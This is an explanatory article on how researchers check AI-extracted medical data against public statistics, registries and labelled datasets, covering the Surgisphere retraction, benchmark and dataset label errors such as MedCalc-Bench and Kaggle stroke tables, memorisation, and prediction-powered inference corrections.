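Public statistics helped to expose one of the best-known failures in recent medical research. Surgisphere, a small American company, claimed to run a huge database of hospital records. Hospitals supposedly sent their data to a server in the United States more or less in real time, according to StatsChat (2020), a statistics blog at the University of Auckland. The company also claimed to have AI algorithms for analysing the data (NeuroLogica Blog, 2020). Nobody has shown that an AI system produced the figures, but, as with much AI-made data, outsiders could not see how the records had become a table.

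On 22 May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study of the database by the heart specialist Mandeep Mehra, Surgisphere's founder Sapan Desai and two colleagues. Offord reports in *Disputed Hydroxychloroquine Study Brings Scrutiny to Surgisphere* that it covered 96,032 COVID-19 patients in 671 hospitals on six continents, and that only Surgisphere had access to the data. The study examined hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that many doctors were then trying against COVID-19. In the study, 18.0% of patients on the drug alone died in hospital, compared with 9.3% of patients who received neither it nor the related drug chloroquine. After adjustment for other differences, the hazard ratio was 1.34 (1.22–1.46). Dangerous heart rhythms were also more common among patients on the drug.

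Within days, the World Health Organization (WHO) paused recruitment to the hydroxychloroquine arm of Solidarity, its international trial. Britain's medicines regulator asked for a pause in hydroxychloroquine trials there, and France halted trials too. ASCOT, a trial in Australia and New Zealand, also stopped recruiting, according to AusDoc's *Accusations fly over ‘integrity’ of Lancet hydroxychloroquine study*.

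Australia was the easiest place to check the data, because it had few COVID-19 patients and good public figures. The study listed 609 patients from five Australian hospitals up to 14 April. StatsChat pointed out that on 10 April an epidemiologist had put the number of hospitalised cases in the whole country at 263. If he was counting only people in hospital at the time, the two figures measure different things, but 609 patients in five hospitals was still hard to believe.

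The deaths were harder to explain. An opinion piece in The Spectator Australia reports 73 deaths in the study and 71 in the entire country by 21 April. A reporting delay could explain the difference of two, but for the study to be right, practically every Australian who had died of COVID-19 would have had to die in one of the same five hospitals.

On 28 May, the statistician James Watson and other researchers sent an open letter to the study's authors and *The Lancet*. According to The BMJ's *Covid-19* (2020), 146 researchers raised concerns. The letter, *Concerns regarding the statistical analysis and data integrity* (Watson and colleagues, 2020), makes a similar comparison for Africa. If the study's data were correct, nearly 25% of the continent's COVID-19 cases and 40% of its deaths would have occurred in hospitals that worked with Surgisphere and had sophisticated electronic monitoring.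 The letter also notes that average doses were 100 mg above American recommendations, although two-thirds of the data came from North America.

Other warning signs were visible without outside figures. The share of patients who received antiviral drugs was between 40.2% and 40.8% on five continents and 38.4% on the sixth, according to an earlier comment by Watson on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science (2020). Hospitals in such different countries are very unlikely to have treated a new disease so uniformly. Reading errors by an AI system, such as filling gaps with a typical value, could produce this uniformity, but so could invented data.

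Surgisphere explained the Australian figures by saying that a hospital in Asia had registered itself as Australasian and that the correct number of Australian patients was 63. This correction removed the conflict with the official statistics, so critics relying on totals alone would have had little left to dispute about Australia. Journalists from *The Guardian* instead contacted seven Australian hospitals, and none had heard of Surgisphere, according to Live Science.

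Watson and colleagues had asked Surgisphere to release totals for each hospital and let an independent group check the analysis. Mehra and his co-authors then arranged an outside review, with Desai's consent. *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* (2020) describes the review's aims as establishing where the data came from, confirming that the database was complete and repeating the analysis. Surgisphere refused to hand over the full dataset and its contracts with hospitals, citing confidentiality, so the reviewers could not carry out the review. On 4 June, the three authors other than Desai retracted the study. About an hour later, *The New England Journal of Medicine* retracted another paper based on Surgisphere data. According to MORU, the research unit in Thailand where Watson works, that paper's database also conflicted with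 public figures. For both Britain and Turkey, it contained more hospital patients than the country had at the time.

### What the RECOVERY trial added

The public figures showed that the data could not be right as published, but they could not show whether hydroxychloroquine helps or harms patients with COVID-19, because a false dataset can still happen to give the right answer about a drug. Only randomized trials could settle that question.

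The WHO restarted its trial on 3 June, a day before the retraction, after a committee reviewed the deaths so far and found no reason to change the protocol, according to RACGP's *Questions over WHO decision to pause global hydroxychloroquine trial*. *COVID-19 therapeutics* reports that on 5 June, RECOVERY, a large British trial, stopped enrolling patients in its hydroxychloroquine arm because the drug had not improved survival. In RECOVERY's final results, 27.0% of the 1,561 patients on hydroxychloroquine and 25.0% of the 3,155 on usual care died within 28 days. The rate ratio was 1.09 (0.97–1.23), so the trial found no benefit, and its margin of error excluded an increase in deaths as large as the one in the retracted study.

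RECOVERY alone could not have exposed Surgisphere. The gap between Surgisphere's 1.34 and RECOVERY's 1.09 is too large to be chance (z is about 2.7 by the test used for trial emulations), but genuine hospital records could easily produce a gap that size if doctors gave the drug to sicker patients. If RECOVERY had found that the drug killed people, many readers would have taken the Surgisphere study as confirmed, even though nobody could verify a single patient in it.

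Researchers disagreed about whether the trials should have paused. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought the WHO's decision was reasonable because the drug might have been doing more harm than good. Peter Horby, one of RECOVERY's leaders, called decisions to halt trials because of an observational study "completely unjustified", according to Medical Xpress' *The Lancet doubts over hydroxychloroquine study see WHO restart trials* (2020). His case is strong when a trial's own committee can review the deaths in each arm within days, as the WHO's did. Pausing a trial also delays its results, which are the only evidence that can correct a false alarm.

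### Running the AI on public records with labels

A dataset with correct totals can still be wrong about individual patients. Researchers can look for such errors using a public dataset in which experts have marked the right answers. The 2018 n2c2 dataset contains 505 hospital discharge summaries from MIMIC, the intensive care database in Boston. Experts marked the drugs in each summary, their doses and any harm they caused. Researchers can train a system on 303 of the summaries and test it on the other 202, then calculate its precision and sensitivity for each kind of fact.

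Peng and colleagues used this dataset to test GatorTron, a language model trained on more than 90 billion words of mostly clinical text. The model's F1 score was 0.89 for finding the relevant terms and 0.96 for linking them, such as a dose to its drug. Balaji, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Metastasis Extraction From Non–Small Cell Lung Cancer Clinical Notes*, cite these results as a reason for using GatorTron in their study at Emory University. The model had to decide from a patient's notes whether lung cancer had spread. Its F1 score was 0.46, no better than chance, before further training and 0.72 after training on data from Emory's patients.

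Part of the drop comes from the difference between the tasks. A drug and its dose usually appear together in one summary, while evidence of a metastasis may be scattered over dozens of notes. The Emory labels also came from a cancer registry and were less reliable than purpose-made ones. Still, a hospital relying on the public score would have expected far better data than it got.

Records in public datasets tend to be tidier than the ones researchers need to process. In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026) had a language model use unprocessed hospital records to answer questions for two national heart disease registries. Experienced abstractors had narrowed down which documents the model needed for each question, but the model was still far less accurate than people. Its accuracy fell steadily as the questions became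 more ambiguous and required more clinical reasoning. Two of the four researchers work for Carta Healthcare, which sells registry abstraction, so they have a commercial interest in how hospitals divide this work between people and AI.

A public dataset is most useful for rejecting a system with little effort. A system that confuses doses in tidy summaries is unlikely to do better with messier records. A good score is weaker evidence than a bad one, even if the labels are correct and the model was not trained on the same records.

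### Linking the same patients to a registry

Linkage tests the AI on the study's own patients. Researchers match each person in the AI-collected data with the same person in another source, usually by identity number or by name and date of birth. They can then sort the results into a two-by-two table, as they would when comparing the AI with human reviewers, but without rereading the records.

Balaji and colleagues linked the notes of lung cancer patients to the cancer registry at Emory's Winship Cancer Institute. They began with 1,260 patients, but the registry entries on metastases were missing or unknown for 675 of them. The final analysis included 579 patients, with 116 in the test group. The best model was MedGemma, the same open model that the bowel disease researchers used. Its results differed from the registry's for 23 of the 116 test patients. It reported metastases in 15 patients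 who had none according to the registry and missed eight who did. Because these errors partly cancelled out, MedGemma's total was only seven patients higher than the registry's.

The team then read the notes of the 23 patients to find out why the two sources differed:

| Reason for the disagreement | Patients |
|---|---|
| Notes clearly documented a metastasis that the registry lacked | 9 |
| Available notes did not contain the relevant information | 6 |
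| Notes were ambiguous | 6 |
| MedGemma was plainly wrong | 2 |

If MedGemma was right in all nine cases in the first row, its accuracy was 88% instead of 80%. In some of those cases, the registry entry may have been correct when it was made, and doctors confirmed the metastasis later. The team read only the records on which the two sources disagreed, so it could not find mistakes that both sources made.

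Registrars work largely from the same hospital records as the AI, so shared mistakes are quite possible. A death register is a more independent check on whether a patient has died.

In the Korean breast cancer study, Claude's data contained 41 deaths in the survival analysis and the manual data only 11, although the surgeons had followed their patients for about three months longer. Kang and colleagues suggest that people working through many records may overlook deaths mentioned in unexpected places, but acknowledge that the additional deaths could be extraction errors. They had no register to check against. Matching both groups to a national death register would show how many of the 41 patients had died and how many deaths each method had missed.

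Linking patients to a register also introduces errors. Suppose the AI correctly records 90 deaths in a study. If the matching fails for 5% of patients, perhaps because they changed their names, four or five of those deaths will have no counterpart in the register and will look like the AI's mistakes. The same problem can occur with patients who moved abroad. These failures do more harm if they are concentrated in one treatment group.

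### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

Some hospital databases contain two measurements of the same thing, so researchers can compare them without linking to an outside source. Blood oxygen measurement illustrates this, although it involves no AI. A pulse oximeter, a clip that shines light through a finger, estimates how much oxygen the blood carries. A laboratory test of arterial blood is more accurate, and intensive care patients often have both measurements.

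*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared pulse oximeter readings with paired blood tests. At the University of Michigan's hospital, when the oximeter showed a reassuring 92–96%, the blood test showed dangerously low oxygen, below 88%, in 11.7% of measurements in Black patients and 3.6% in white patients. In a database of intensive care patients from many hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

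The databases recorded race, not skin colour, but darker skin probably explains the errors because it absorbs more of the pulse oximeter's light. The average error across all patients would have hidden most of the problem because white patients greatly outnumbered Black patients. Paired comparisons, including those between AI-extracted values and a hospital's laboratory tables, can reveal errors only in patients who have both values, and doctors order arterial blood tests mainly for very ill patients.

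### When correct data do not match

AI-collected data can also differ from public figures without being wrong, for example because the two sources cover different periods. In Emory's registry, 15% of the 579 lung cancer patients had brain metastases at diagnosis, but up to half of people with this type of cancer develop them eventually. An AI system that processed every note from diagnosis to death could correctly report several times the registry's figure. Balaji and colleagues avoided this problem by using only notes written within 30 days of the diagnosis.

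The AI-collected data and the public figures may also cover different patients. Kang and colleagues selected breast cancer patients who had surgery, which doctors seldom perform at stage IV, when the cancer has spread to distant organs. Claude's data from the Korean hospitals contained no stage IV patients, and the manual data contained only six. Comparing Claude's data with figures for all breast cancer patients would therefore overstate how many advanced cases the AI missed.

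Two sources can also define the same word differently. MedGemma marked about 11 of Emory's 116 test patients as having cancer in distant lymph nodes, while the registry listed two. The model may have invented some of these cases, or it may have counted nodes that registrars classify as close to the tumour. Researchers would have to read the notes to find out, then either correct the model's instructions or compare a broader category that both sources define the same way.

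Official figures can also differ between sources and change after publication. In *Underreporting of Death by COVID-19 in Brazil's Second Most Populous State*, Alves, de Souza and colleagues (2020) found a 109% discrepancy between official sources covering the same period. An accurate AI count could therefore match one government database but appear badly wrong when compared with another. *Establishing an ad hoc COVID-19 mortality surveillance during the first epidemic wave* reports that Belgian officials removed 370 COVID-19 deaths from figures they had already published. Of these, 148 were duplicates, 123 were deaths from other causes and 99 were data-entry errors.

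A mismatch can have so many innocent explanations that researchers may dismiss a real warning. They can test an explanation by predicting what else should be true if it is correct. If the mismatch arose because the sources cover different periods, it should shrink when researchers restrict both to the same dates. If a hospital was listed under the wrong country, someone at that hospital should be able to confirm that it supplied the data.

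## Errors in the public datasets themselves

Researchers who check data collected by AI against a public dataset normally treat the dataset as correct. Errors in the dataset can therefore make a good AI system fail the comparison or let a bad one pass. A bad system is most likely to pass when software made the dataset's labels, when nobody knows where the records came from, or when the AI learned the labels during training.

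### Chest X-rays labelled from their reports

In 2017, the US National Institutes of Health released ChestX-ray14, a set of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 findings such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung. Software assigned the labels by searching the radiologists' original reports for disease names and applying rules to discard negative statements such as "no sign of pneumonia". No radiologist looked at the images to assign the labels. The developers estimated that the labels were more than 90% accurate, but they had tested the software against human readings of reports. Their figure therefore measured how well the software extracted findings from text, not whether the findings were visible in the images.

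A radiologist writes a report to answer another doctor's question, often with the patient's history at hand. She may write "no change since yesterday" without repeating the earlier findings, or mention a disease that the image doesn't show. Labels extracted from reports by software would therefore differ from what the images show even if the software made no mistakes.

For *Exploring Large-scale Public Medical Image Datasets* (2020), radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner reviewed about 700 X-rays from ChestX-ray14 and a second public dataset. For most findings in ChestX-ray14, the precision of the labels was 10–30% lower than the developers had documented. One radiologist's reading without the patient's history is an imperfect standard, especially for pneumonia, which can look like several other conditions on an X-ray. His review is therefore better evidence that the labels were unreliable than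 of their exact error rate.

Many of the images labelled as a collapsed lung also showed a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat it. A program can do well on such images by recognising the tube. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures* (2020), Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a program scored 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Patients without a drain may still need treatment, but the overall score did not show how much worse the program did on them.

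### GPT-4's answers in MedCalc-Bench

MedCalc-Bench tests whether a language model can calculate medical scores from a description of a patient. One of these scores, LACE, estimates the risk that a patient will soon return to hospital. For example, a man who came in as an emergency and stayed four days gets 4 points for the length of his stay, 3 for the emergency, 2 for his other illnesses and 2 for two recent visits to the emergency department, for a total of 11. Misreading a fact or using a wrong scoring rule can change the total.

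The benchmark contains 11,100 questions about cases from published medical papers, including 1,047 for testing. According to *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 matched each case to a question, GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts, and a program written for each score combined them to produce the answer. The developers also reviewed the test questions by hand.

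Ye and colleagues used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to look for errors in the test answers. In the first round, they gave Gemini the case, the official answer and the steps behind it, and let it look up scoring rules on the web. Gemini assessed each answer five times, and the team counted an answer as a likely error if at least four runs flagged it. In total, 279 answers (26.6%) met this threshold.

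In the second round, Gemini received only the case and the question and calculated the answer itself, again five times. The runs agreed well enough to give a usable answer for 887 questions. For 220 of these, Gemini's answer differed from the official one by more than 5%, the benchmark's tolerance. For another 66, Gemini concluded that the case lacked information the calculation required. These 286 questions make up 27.3% of the test set.

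There were three main kinds of error. Some extracted facts were wrong, as when GPT-4 apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin and entered a physiologically impossible value. Some scoring programs were wrong, including one that counted the same item twice in the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness. Some questions did not fit the patient, such as one that asked for a correction doctors apply when blood sugar is high, although the patient's was low.

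The two rounds gave almost the same error rate, but this is weak confirmation because the same model did both. If Gemini misinterprets a scoring rule, all ten runs can repeat the mistake. Three physicians on the team therefore recalculated the answers to 50 of the flagged questions, in most cases without seeing either existing answer. Their results matched the official answer for 10 questions and Gemini's for 37.

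The team chose these 50 questions from a list ranked by how far the two answers differed, so the physicians' results don't apply to the whole test set. But 10 of the 50 flagged answers were right, which casts doubt on the study's claim that "at least 27%" of the labels are likely wrong or impossible to compute. If the same share of all 286 flagged answers were right, about 229 would be wrong, or 22% of the test set. The true number could be higher, because no physician checked the 160 questions on which Gemini's runs disagreed or the 601 on which Gemini and the official answer agreed.

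Some questions have more than one defensible answer. Doctors convert opioid doses into equivalent doses of morphine, and the official American conversion for methadone has changed. A dose of 80 mg of methadone a day counts as 960 mg of morphine under the older rule and 376 mg under the current one. Other cases describe weeks of illness without specifying which day's score the model should calculate.

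The faulty answers lowered the scores of good models. Ye and colleagues tested four leading models in February 2026. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the official answers, and the same outputs scored 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the corrected answers. If the corrected answers contain no errors, a perfect model would score only about 68% against the official ones (601 of 887). Once models approach that score, their ranking depends largely on which of the wrong answers they happen to match.

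The developers of MedCalc-Bench began releasing revised versions in November 2025, but a corrected dataset does not immediately replace the old one. When Ye and colleagues tried to reproduce the results that Anthropic published in January 2026 at the launch of Claude for Healthcare, they came closer with the original version than with a revised one.

### Why a model can score well against wrong labels

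Suppose the program that produces a benchmark's answers counts one item twice in both the training and test questions, which makes 20% of the answers wrong. A model that follows the correct medical rule will score 80% at most, while a model trained on the faulty answers can learn to count the item twice and score 100%. If the same number of answers were wrong at random, no model could predict which ones, and neither model could be expected to score above 80%. Systematic errors therefore do more harm in a benchmark than random ones, because they can give the worse model the higher score.

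Medical AI is usually trained as if correct, objective labels exist. Cabitza (2026) calls this assumption perhaps the field's most fundamental flaw. Splitting a dataset into training and test parts is the standard precaution against a model that has merely memorised its examples, but it doesn't protect against label errors, because both parts contain the same kind of error.

Ye and colleagues measured the effect on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They trained one copy to match the official MedCalc-Bench answers and another to match Gemini's. Before training, the model got 28% of the 50 physician-checked questions right. Late in training, the copy trained with the official answers averaged 38.4%, and the copy trained with Gemini's averaged 51.9%. The gap is about seven questions, and the team had chosen all 50 because the two sets of answers disagreed on them, so the gap is weak evidence of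 the effect on ordinary questions.

On the larger set of 887 questions, the copy trained on Gemini's answers led 71.4% to 62.6%. But the answer key for that test also came from Gemini, so this copy could have scored higher because it had learned Gemini's habits, including its mistakes. On other medical tests, it led by only about 1 point.

### Stroke and diabetes records of unknown origin

Readers can check an answer in MedCalc-Bench by recalculating it from the published case, but they can't check two popular tables on Kaggle, a data-sharing website owned by Google, in this way. One table covers just over 5,000 people, including their body mass index, smoking status and whether they had a stroke. The other covers about 100,000 people and records whether they had diabetes.

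In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance in clinical prediction model research*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) looked for information on when, where, why and how the data in the stroke and diabetes tables were collected. They used nine items from TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for reporting prediction models. Both tables scored 0 out of 9, according to QUT (2026), the Australian university where Gibson and his colleague Adrian Barnett work. Estonia's public broadcaster summarised a report in *Nature* in ERR Novaator's *Inimeste ravi toetavad TI-mudelid põhinevad kohati kahtlastel andmetel*. According to that summary, the uploader of the stroke table told users that its source was confidential, and the uploader of the diabetes table cited privacy rules for not naming its source.

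The 100,000 people in the diabetes table have only 18 different blood sugar values. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026) reports that the tables also contain thousands of duplicated observations and very few missing values. Tables of real patient data usually have gaps because patients miss appointments and skip tests.

These signs justify suspicion but do not prove that anyone invented the data. A table may have few gaps because someone deleted the incomplete records before uploading it. Rounding, or grouping values to protect privacy, can reduce thousands of blood sugar readings to a handful of distinct values. Two real people can also have identical rows if the table has few columns and coarse values. The data may also be synthetic, generated by a program for teaching or for testing software, which is harmless if the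 uploader labels them clearly. According to *Nature*'s report, as quoted in Duke AI Health's *AI Health Friday Roundup* (2026), the researchers "suspect that the data could have been fabricated". In the peer-reviewed article, Gibson and colleagues state that they could not verify the authenticity of either table, which is reason enough not to check other data against these tables.

The team's February 2026 preprint listed 124 papers with prediction models that were nonetheless built on one of the tables, and the final article lists 125. Several of these papers gave incompatible sources for the stroke data, including clinics in Bangladesh, the World Health Organization and records from the consulting firm McKinsey.

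Some of the models may have reached patients. Gibson and colleagues found evidence of clinical use for three, and a medical device patent cites another. The evidence seems to come mainly from the papers themselves. One states that an Indonesian hospital would use the model, and another that its model was being deployed in a local heart clinic. News reports differ on the details. Exame (2026), a Brazilian magazine, notes that nobody has confirmed a wrong diagnosis. Another 11 models became computer or phone tools, and two of these, both stroke risk calculators, were still online when The Medical Republic published *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*.

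When Barnett and Gibson raised concerns about one paper, its corresponding author replied that 25 other articles had used the same data. *Scientific Reports* retracted the paper in April because its authors could not show where the data came from. M. Karpagam, who helped develop another of the models, told *Nature* that developers often test their methods on public data and that her team had not intended any clinical conclusions. This defence is reasonable for papers that draw no such conclusions, but 67% of the stroke papers and 80% of the diabetes papers made practical recommendations. According to QUT, journals had retracted seven papers based on the two tables by 10 July.

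Kaggle replied that it relies on its users to describe where data come from, that the two tables do not break its rules, and that synthetic data on the site are legitimate but not meant as evidence for medical decisions. It did remove a different dataset, a collection of face images that researchers had used to train programs to detect stroke. The images included celebrities and people with Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis not caused by stroke. Barnett had tried and failed months earlier to convince Kaggle that the collection was scientifically worthless. According to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026), Kaggle removed it only after a Canadian dental journal complained that some of the photographs were its own. The stroke table was still available in late July.

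### When the AI has already seen the answers

Even a dataset with correct labels and a known source can mislead if the AI learned the dataset's answers in training. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in a large collection, much of it from the internet. If a passage occurs often enough in that collection, the model may be able to reproduce it word for word, which researchers call memorisation. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2023) showed that larger models memorise more, and that models are more likely to memorise passages that occur many times.

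Popular public datasets tend to exist in many copies. *Copycats* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2024) describes how medical image collections have spread to sites such as Kaggle and Hugging Face, where any user can upload a version. Duplication is also a weakness of MedCalc-Bench, because its cases come from openly available papers and its answers are on public websites.

*Elephants Never Forget* (Bordt, Nori and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised well-known public tables by giving them several consecutive rows and asking for the next one. The models could reproduce parts of many of the tables, including a small diabetes dataset that students have used for decades. They also made better predictions on the tables they had memorised than on tables published after their training. The study shows that memorisation is a real problem, but both models are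 now old and a famous teaching table is an extreme case, so it doesn't show how much of any hospital database a current model has memorised.

Datasets with controlled access are less likely to be in a model's training text than open ones, such as a table on Kaggle. People who use MIMIC, the Boston hospital database, have to sign an agreement not to pass the records on, although someone may have uploaded a copy anyway. AI companies seldom publish a full list of their training data, so researchers usually have to infer from a model's behavior whether it was trained on a particular dataset.

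A model that has memorised the answers to 30% of a benchmark and gets 75% of the remaining questions right would score 82.5%, but only 75% on a hospital's new patients. If some of the memorised labels are wrong, the model also gets credit for repeating them, so a score higher than the labels' accuracy is a warning sign. The four models that Ye and colleagues tested scored at most 69.4% against the official answers, close to the limit of about 68%, so they had evidently not memorised those answers on a large scale. They may still have seen the published cases, which could make the right facts easier to find.

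### Tests for a dataset used as a yardstick

Before comparing an AI system with a public dataset, researchers should find out who collected the records, where, when and for what purpose, and who or what made the labels. Any hospital or registry named as a source should be able to confirm that it supplied the data. Journalists asked Australian hospitals whether they had supplied data to Surgisphere. Researchers should also compare any downloaded copy with the original release.

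Wide use of a dataset does not show where its data came from. In July 2026, a preprint defended its use of the Kaggle stroke table by noting that more than 100 articles had used it, a figure taken from the study that had warned against the table. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* treats such data more carefully, stating that it is unclear whether its 1,000 records come from real patients and using them only to compare methods. Dominy, in *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset*, describes another flawed Kaggle dataset that reached the medical literature and suggests that enforced systems for recording where data come from could prevent this.

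A dataset with a well-documented source, such as ChestX-ray14, can still have wrong labels, so researchers also need to check the labels. They can have experts relabel a random sample from the original material, which for X-rays is the image rather than the report, without seeing the existing labels. Researchers at Google relabeled more than 4,000 ChestX-ray14 images this way, with several radiologists judging each one, and published the new labels.

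The sample has to include records that nobody has reason to doubt. In MedCalc-Bench, physicians could recalculate the answers to 60 of the 601 questions on which Gemini's answer matched the official one. If they found no errors, the error rate among those 601 questions would probably be below 5%.

A search for duplicates can find both copied records and overlap between the training and test data. Suppose a quarter of the rows in a table have an identical twin, and researchers randomly assign 80% of all rows to training. About a fifth of the test rows will then have a twin in the training set, so a model can reproduce answers it memorized during training. ChestX-ray14 has 3.6 images per patient on average, so researchers have to keep all of a patient's images on the same side of the split, even when no two are identical. For pictures from unknown sources, a reverse image search can quickly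 show where else they have appeared. Barnett used one to match four of the supposed stroke photographs to the dental journal.

The best protection against memorised answers is to test the AI on records written after its training ended, or on hospital records that have never left the building. When researchers have only old records, they can change a fact and see whether the answer changes with it. One MedCalc-Bench case concerns an 87-year-old man who weighs 48 kg and has a blood creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL. The standard formula for how well his kidneys clear creatinine gives:

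(140 − 87) × 48 / (72 × 1.4) = 25.2 mL/min

If the researchers change the creatinine to 2.1, the correct answer falls to 16.8. A model that still answers 25.2 has probably recalled the published answer instead of calculating a new one.

If an AI system does worse on new records than on old ones, it may have memorised the old ones, but the new records may also be harder, for example because the hospital has changed its note templates. To check, researchers can have two people independently label a sample of both sets without the AI's help. If the two agree with each other equally often on the old and the new records, the new ones are probably no harder, and memorisation becomes the more likely explanation.

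## Using a checked sample to correct the whole dataset

Researchers who find errors in data collected by AI can reword the instructions and run the system again, but some errors will remain. If people have read a random sample of the records, the researchers can also use that sample to correct the result for the remaining errors.

Most studies use a checked sample only to find weak variables. In *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), the protocol for a study of AI and prostate scans, two annotators will read the records of at least 200 randomly chosen patients. The team will flag any variable with an F1 below 0.80, then drop it, correct it by hand, or test how much it affects the results. Researchers can also use this kind of sample to estimate how far the AI's errors push an average up or down, and adjust the average by that amount.

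### The correction in numbers

Suppose a language model has processed the records of 50,000 patients and marked 3,000 of them, or 6.0%, as having had a heart attack. Trained readers who have not seen the model's answers then read 1,000 of the records, chosen at random:

| | Heart attack | No heart attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI marked the record | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| AI did not mark it | 25 | 915 | 940 |
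| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The AI marked 60 patients in the sample, but 80 had a heart attack, so its count was too low by 20 in 1,000, or 2 percentage points. The researchers add this gap to the AI's figure for the whole dataset:

corrected rate = AI's average over all records + average of (truth − AI's answer) in the checked sample

corrected rate = 6.0% + 2.0% = 8.0%

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave the method its current name. With n checked records and N records in total, the estimate's variance, which determines its margin of error, is approximately:

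variance = (variance of the gaps) / n + (variance of the AI's answers) / N

The gap is +1 for the 25 missed heart attacks, −1 for the five false ones and 0 for everyone else, which gives a variance of 0.0296. The AI's answers have a variance of 0.06 × 0.94, or 0.0564. Dividing each variance by its number of patients and adding the results gives 0.0296/1,000 + 0.0564/50,000, or about 0.000031. The square root is 0.55 percentage points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of error of 1.1 points.

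| Data used | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answers for 50,000 records | 6.0% | 5.8–6.2% |
| Human answers for 1,000 records | 8.0% | 6.3–9.7% |
| Both, with the correction | 8.0% | 6.9–9.1% |

The AI's answers alone give the narrowest interval, but it is centered on the wrong value. The human-checked sample alone gives an unbiased estimate with a wider interval. Without the AI, people would have to read about 2,400 records to get an interval as narrow as the corrected one.

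The AI helps because its answers can show when the sample is unusual. If the 1,000 records had happened to contain 90 heart attacks, the human answers alone would have given a rate of 9.0%. But the AI might have marked heart attacks in 6.8% of the sample, compared with 6.0% of the whole dataset, a sign that the sample contained too many. Adding the 2.2-percentage-point difference between the human and AI rates in the sample to the AI's 6.0% for the whole dataset would give a corrected rate of 8.2%.

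Having the AI process 500,000 records instead of 50,000 would barely reduce the margin of error, because nearly all of it comes from the checked sample. Checking 4,000 records instead of 1,000 would reduce it to about 0.6 points.

The method corrects the rate but not the individual records. In the 49,000 records nobody read, about 1,200 heart attacks are still missing and about 250 are recorded that didn't happen. The researchers don't know which records are wrong.

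### An old method from survey statistics

The principle comes from two-phase sampling, in which researchers take a cheap measurement of everyone and an accurate one of a smaller group, then combine the two. Barnatchez, Josey and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Estimation of Causal Effects Under Two-Phase Sampling*, trace two-phase sampling to a 1938 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman. Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that their formula for an average is the "difference estimator" of survey statistics. They extended the approach to medians and regression coefficients, and their method requires no assumptions about how the AI works or how accurate it is.

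The corrected estimate is unbiased even if the AI is useless, but it can then be less precise than an estimate from the human sample alone. Suppose a program ignored the records and marked one patient in ten at random. In the checked sample, it would mark about 100 patients, although only 80 had had a heart attack, so the corrected rate would still be about 8%. But the margin of error would be 2.5 points, compared with 1.7 for the human answers alone.

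*Demystifying Prediction-Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) describes a refinement, PPI++, that avoids most of this loss. It gives the AI's answers a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how closely they follow the human answers in the sample. For the random program, the weight would be close to 0, so the result would be essentially the human estimate. In a very small sample, the weight is uncertain, so a poor AI can still make the estimate somewhat worse.

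### Correcting a treatment effect

Researchers can correct a comparison between two treatments by applying the formula to each group separately and subtracting the results. In the earlier trial of an ineffective drug, the AI-collected data showed risks of 9.8% in the control arm and 7.8% in the treated arm. The true risk was 10% in both, so the drug falsely appeared to reduce risk by 2 percentage points.

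If people read 1,000 random records from each arm, they would expect to find 100 heart attacks in each sample. The AI would have marked 98 patients in the control sample and 78 in the treated one. The corrections are therefore 0.2 and 2.2 percentage points, and both risks become 10%.

The correction removes the false benefit from the estimate but widens the margin of error to about 2.1 points in either direction, so even after reading 2,000 records, the researchers cannot rule out a real benefit of 2 points. Without the correction, the interval would have run from 1.2 to 2.8 points, and the benefit would have looked certain.

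Many studies also adjust for characteristics such as age and stage of disease. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced design-based supervised learning, which makes this possible by giving every record a corrected value. Unchecked records keep the AI's answer. For each checked record, researchers subtract the AI's answer from the true value, divide the difference by the record's chance of being chosen for checking, and add the result to the AI's answer.

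In the example with 50,000 patients, each record had a 1 in 50 chance of being checked. A heart attack that the AI missed gets a value of 0 + 50, or 50, because it stands for about 50 missed heart attacks in the whole dataset. A heart attack that the AI recorded by mistake gets 1 − 50, or −49. These values make no sense for a single patient, but their average over all 50,000 records is exactly 8.0%. The researchers then run an ordinary regression on the corrected values instead of the AI's labels.

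The method had little bias on 18 social science classification tasks labeled by language models, and its confidence intervals contained the right answer about as often as they should. It is meant for studies where AI labels the outcome and all the documents are available from the start. Barnatchez and colleagues handle errors in both the treatment and the outcome, which is closer to the case where AI extracts a whole patient history.

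### Why people must read the unmarked records

Many teams check only the records the AI has marked, because there are few of them and most contain something to verify. In the heart attack example, this check would show that 55 of every 60 marked records were marked correctly. A team that used this result to correct its estimate would lower the rate from 6.0% to 5.5%, when the true rate is 8.0%.

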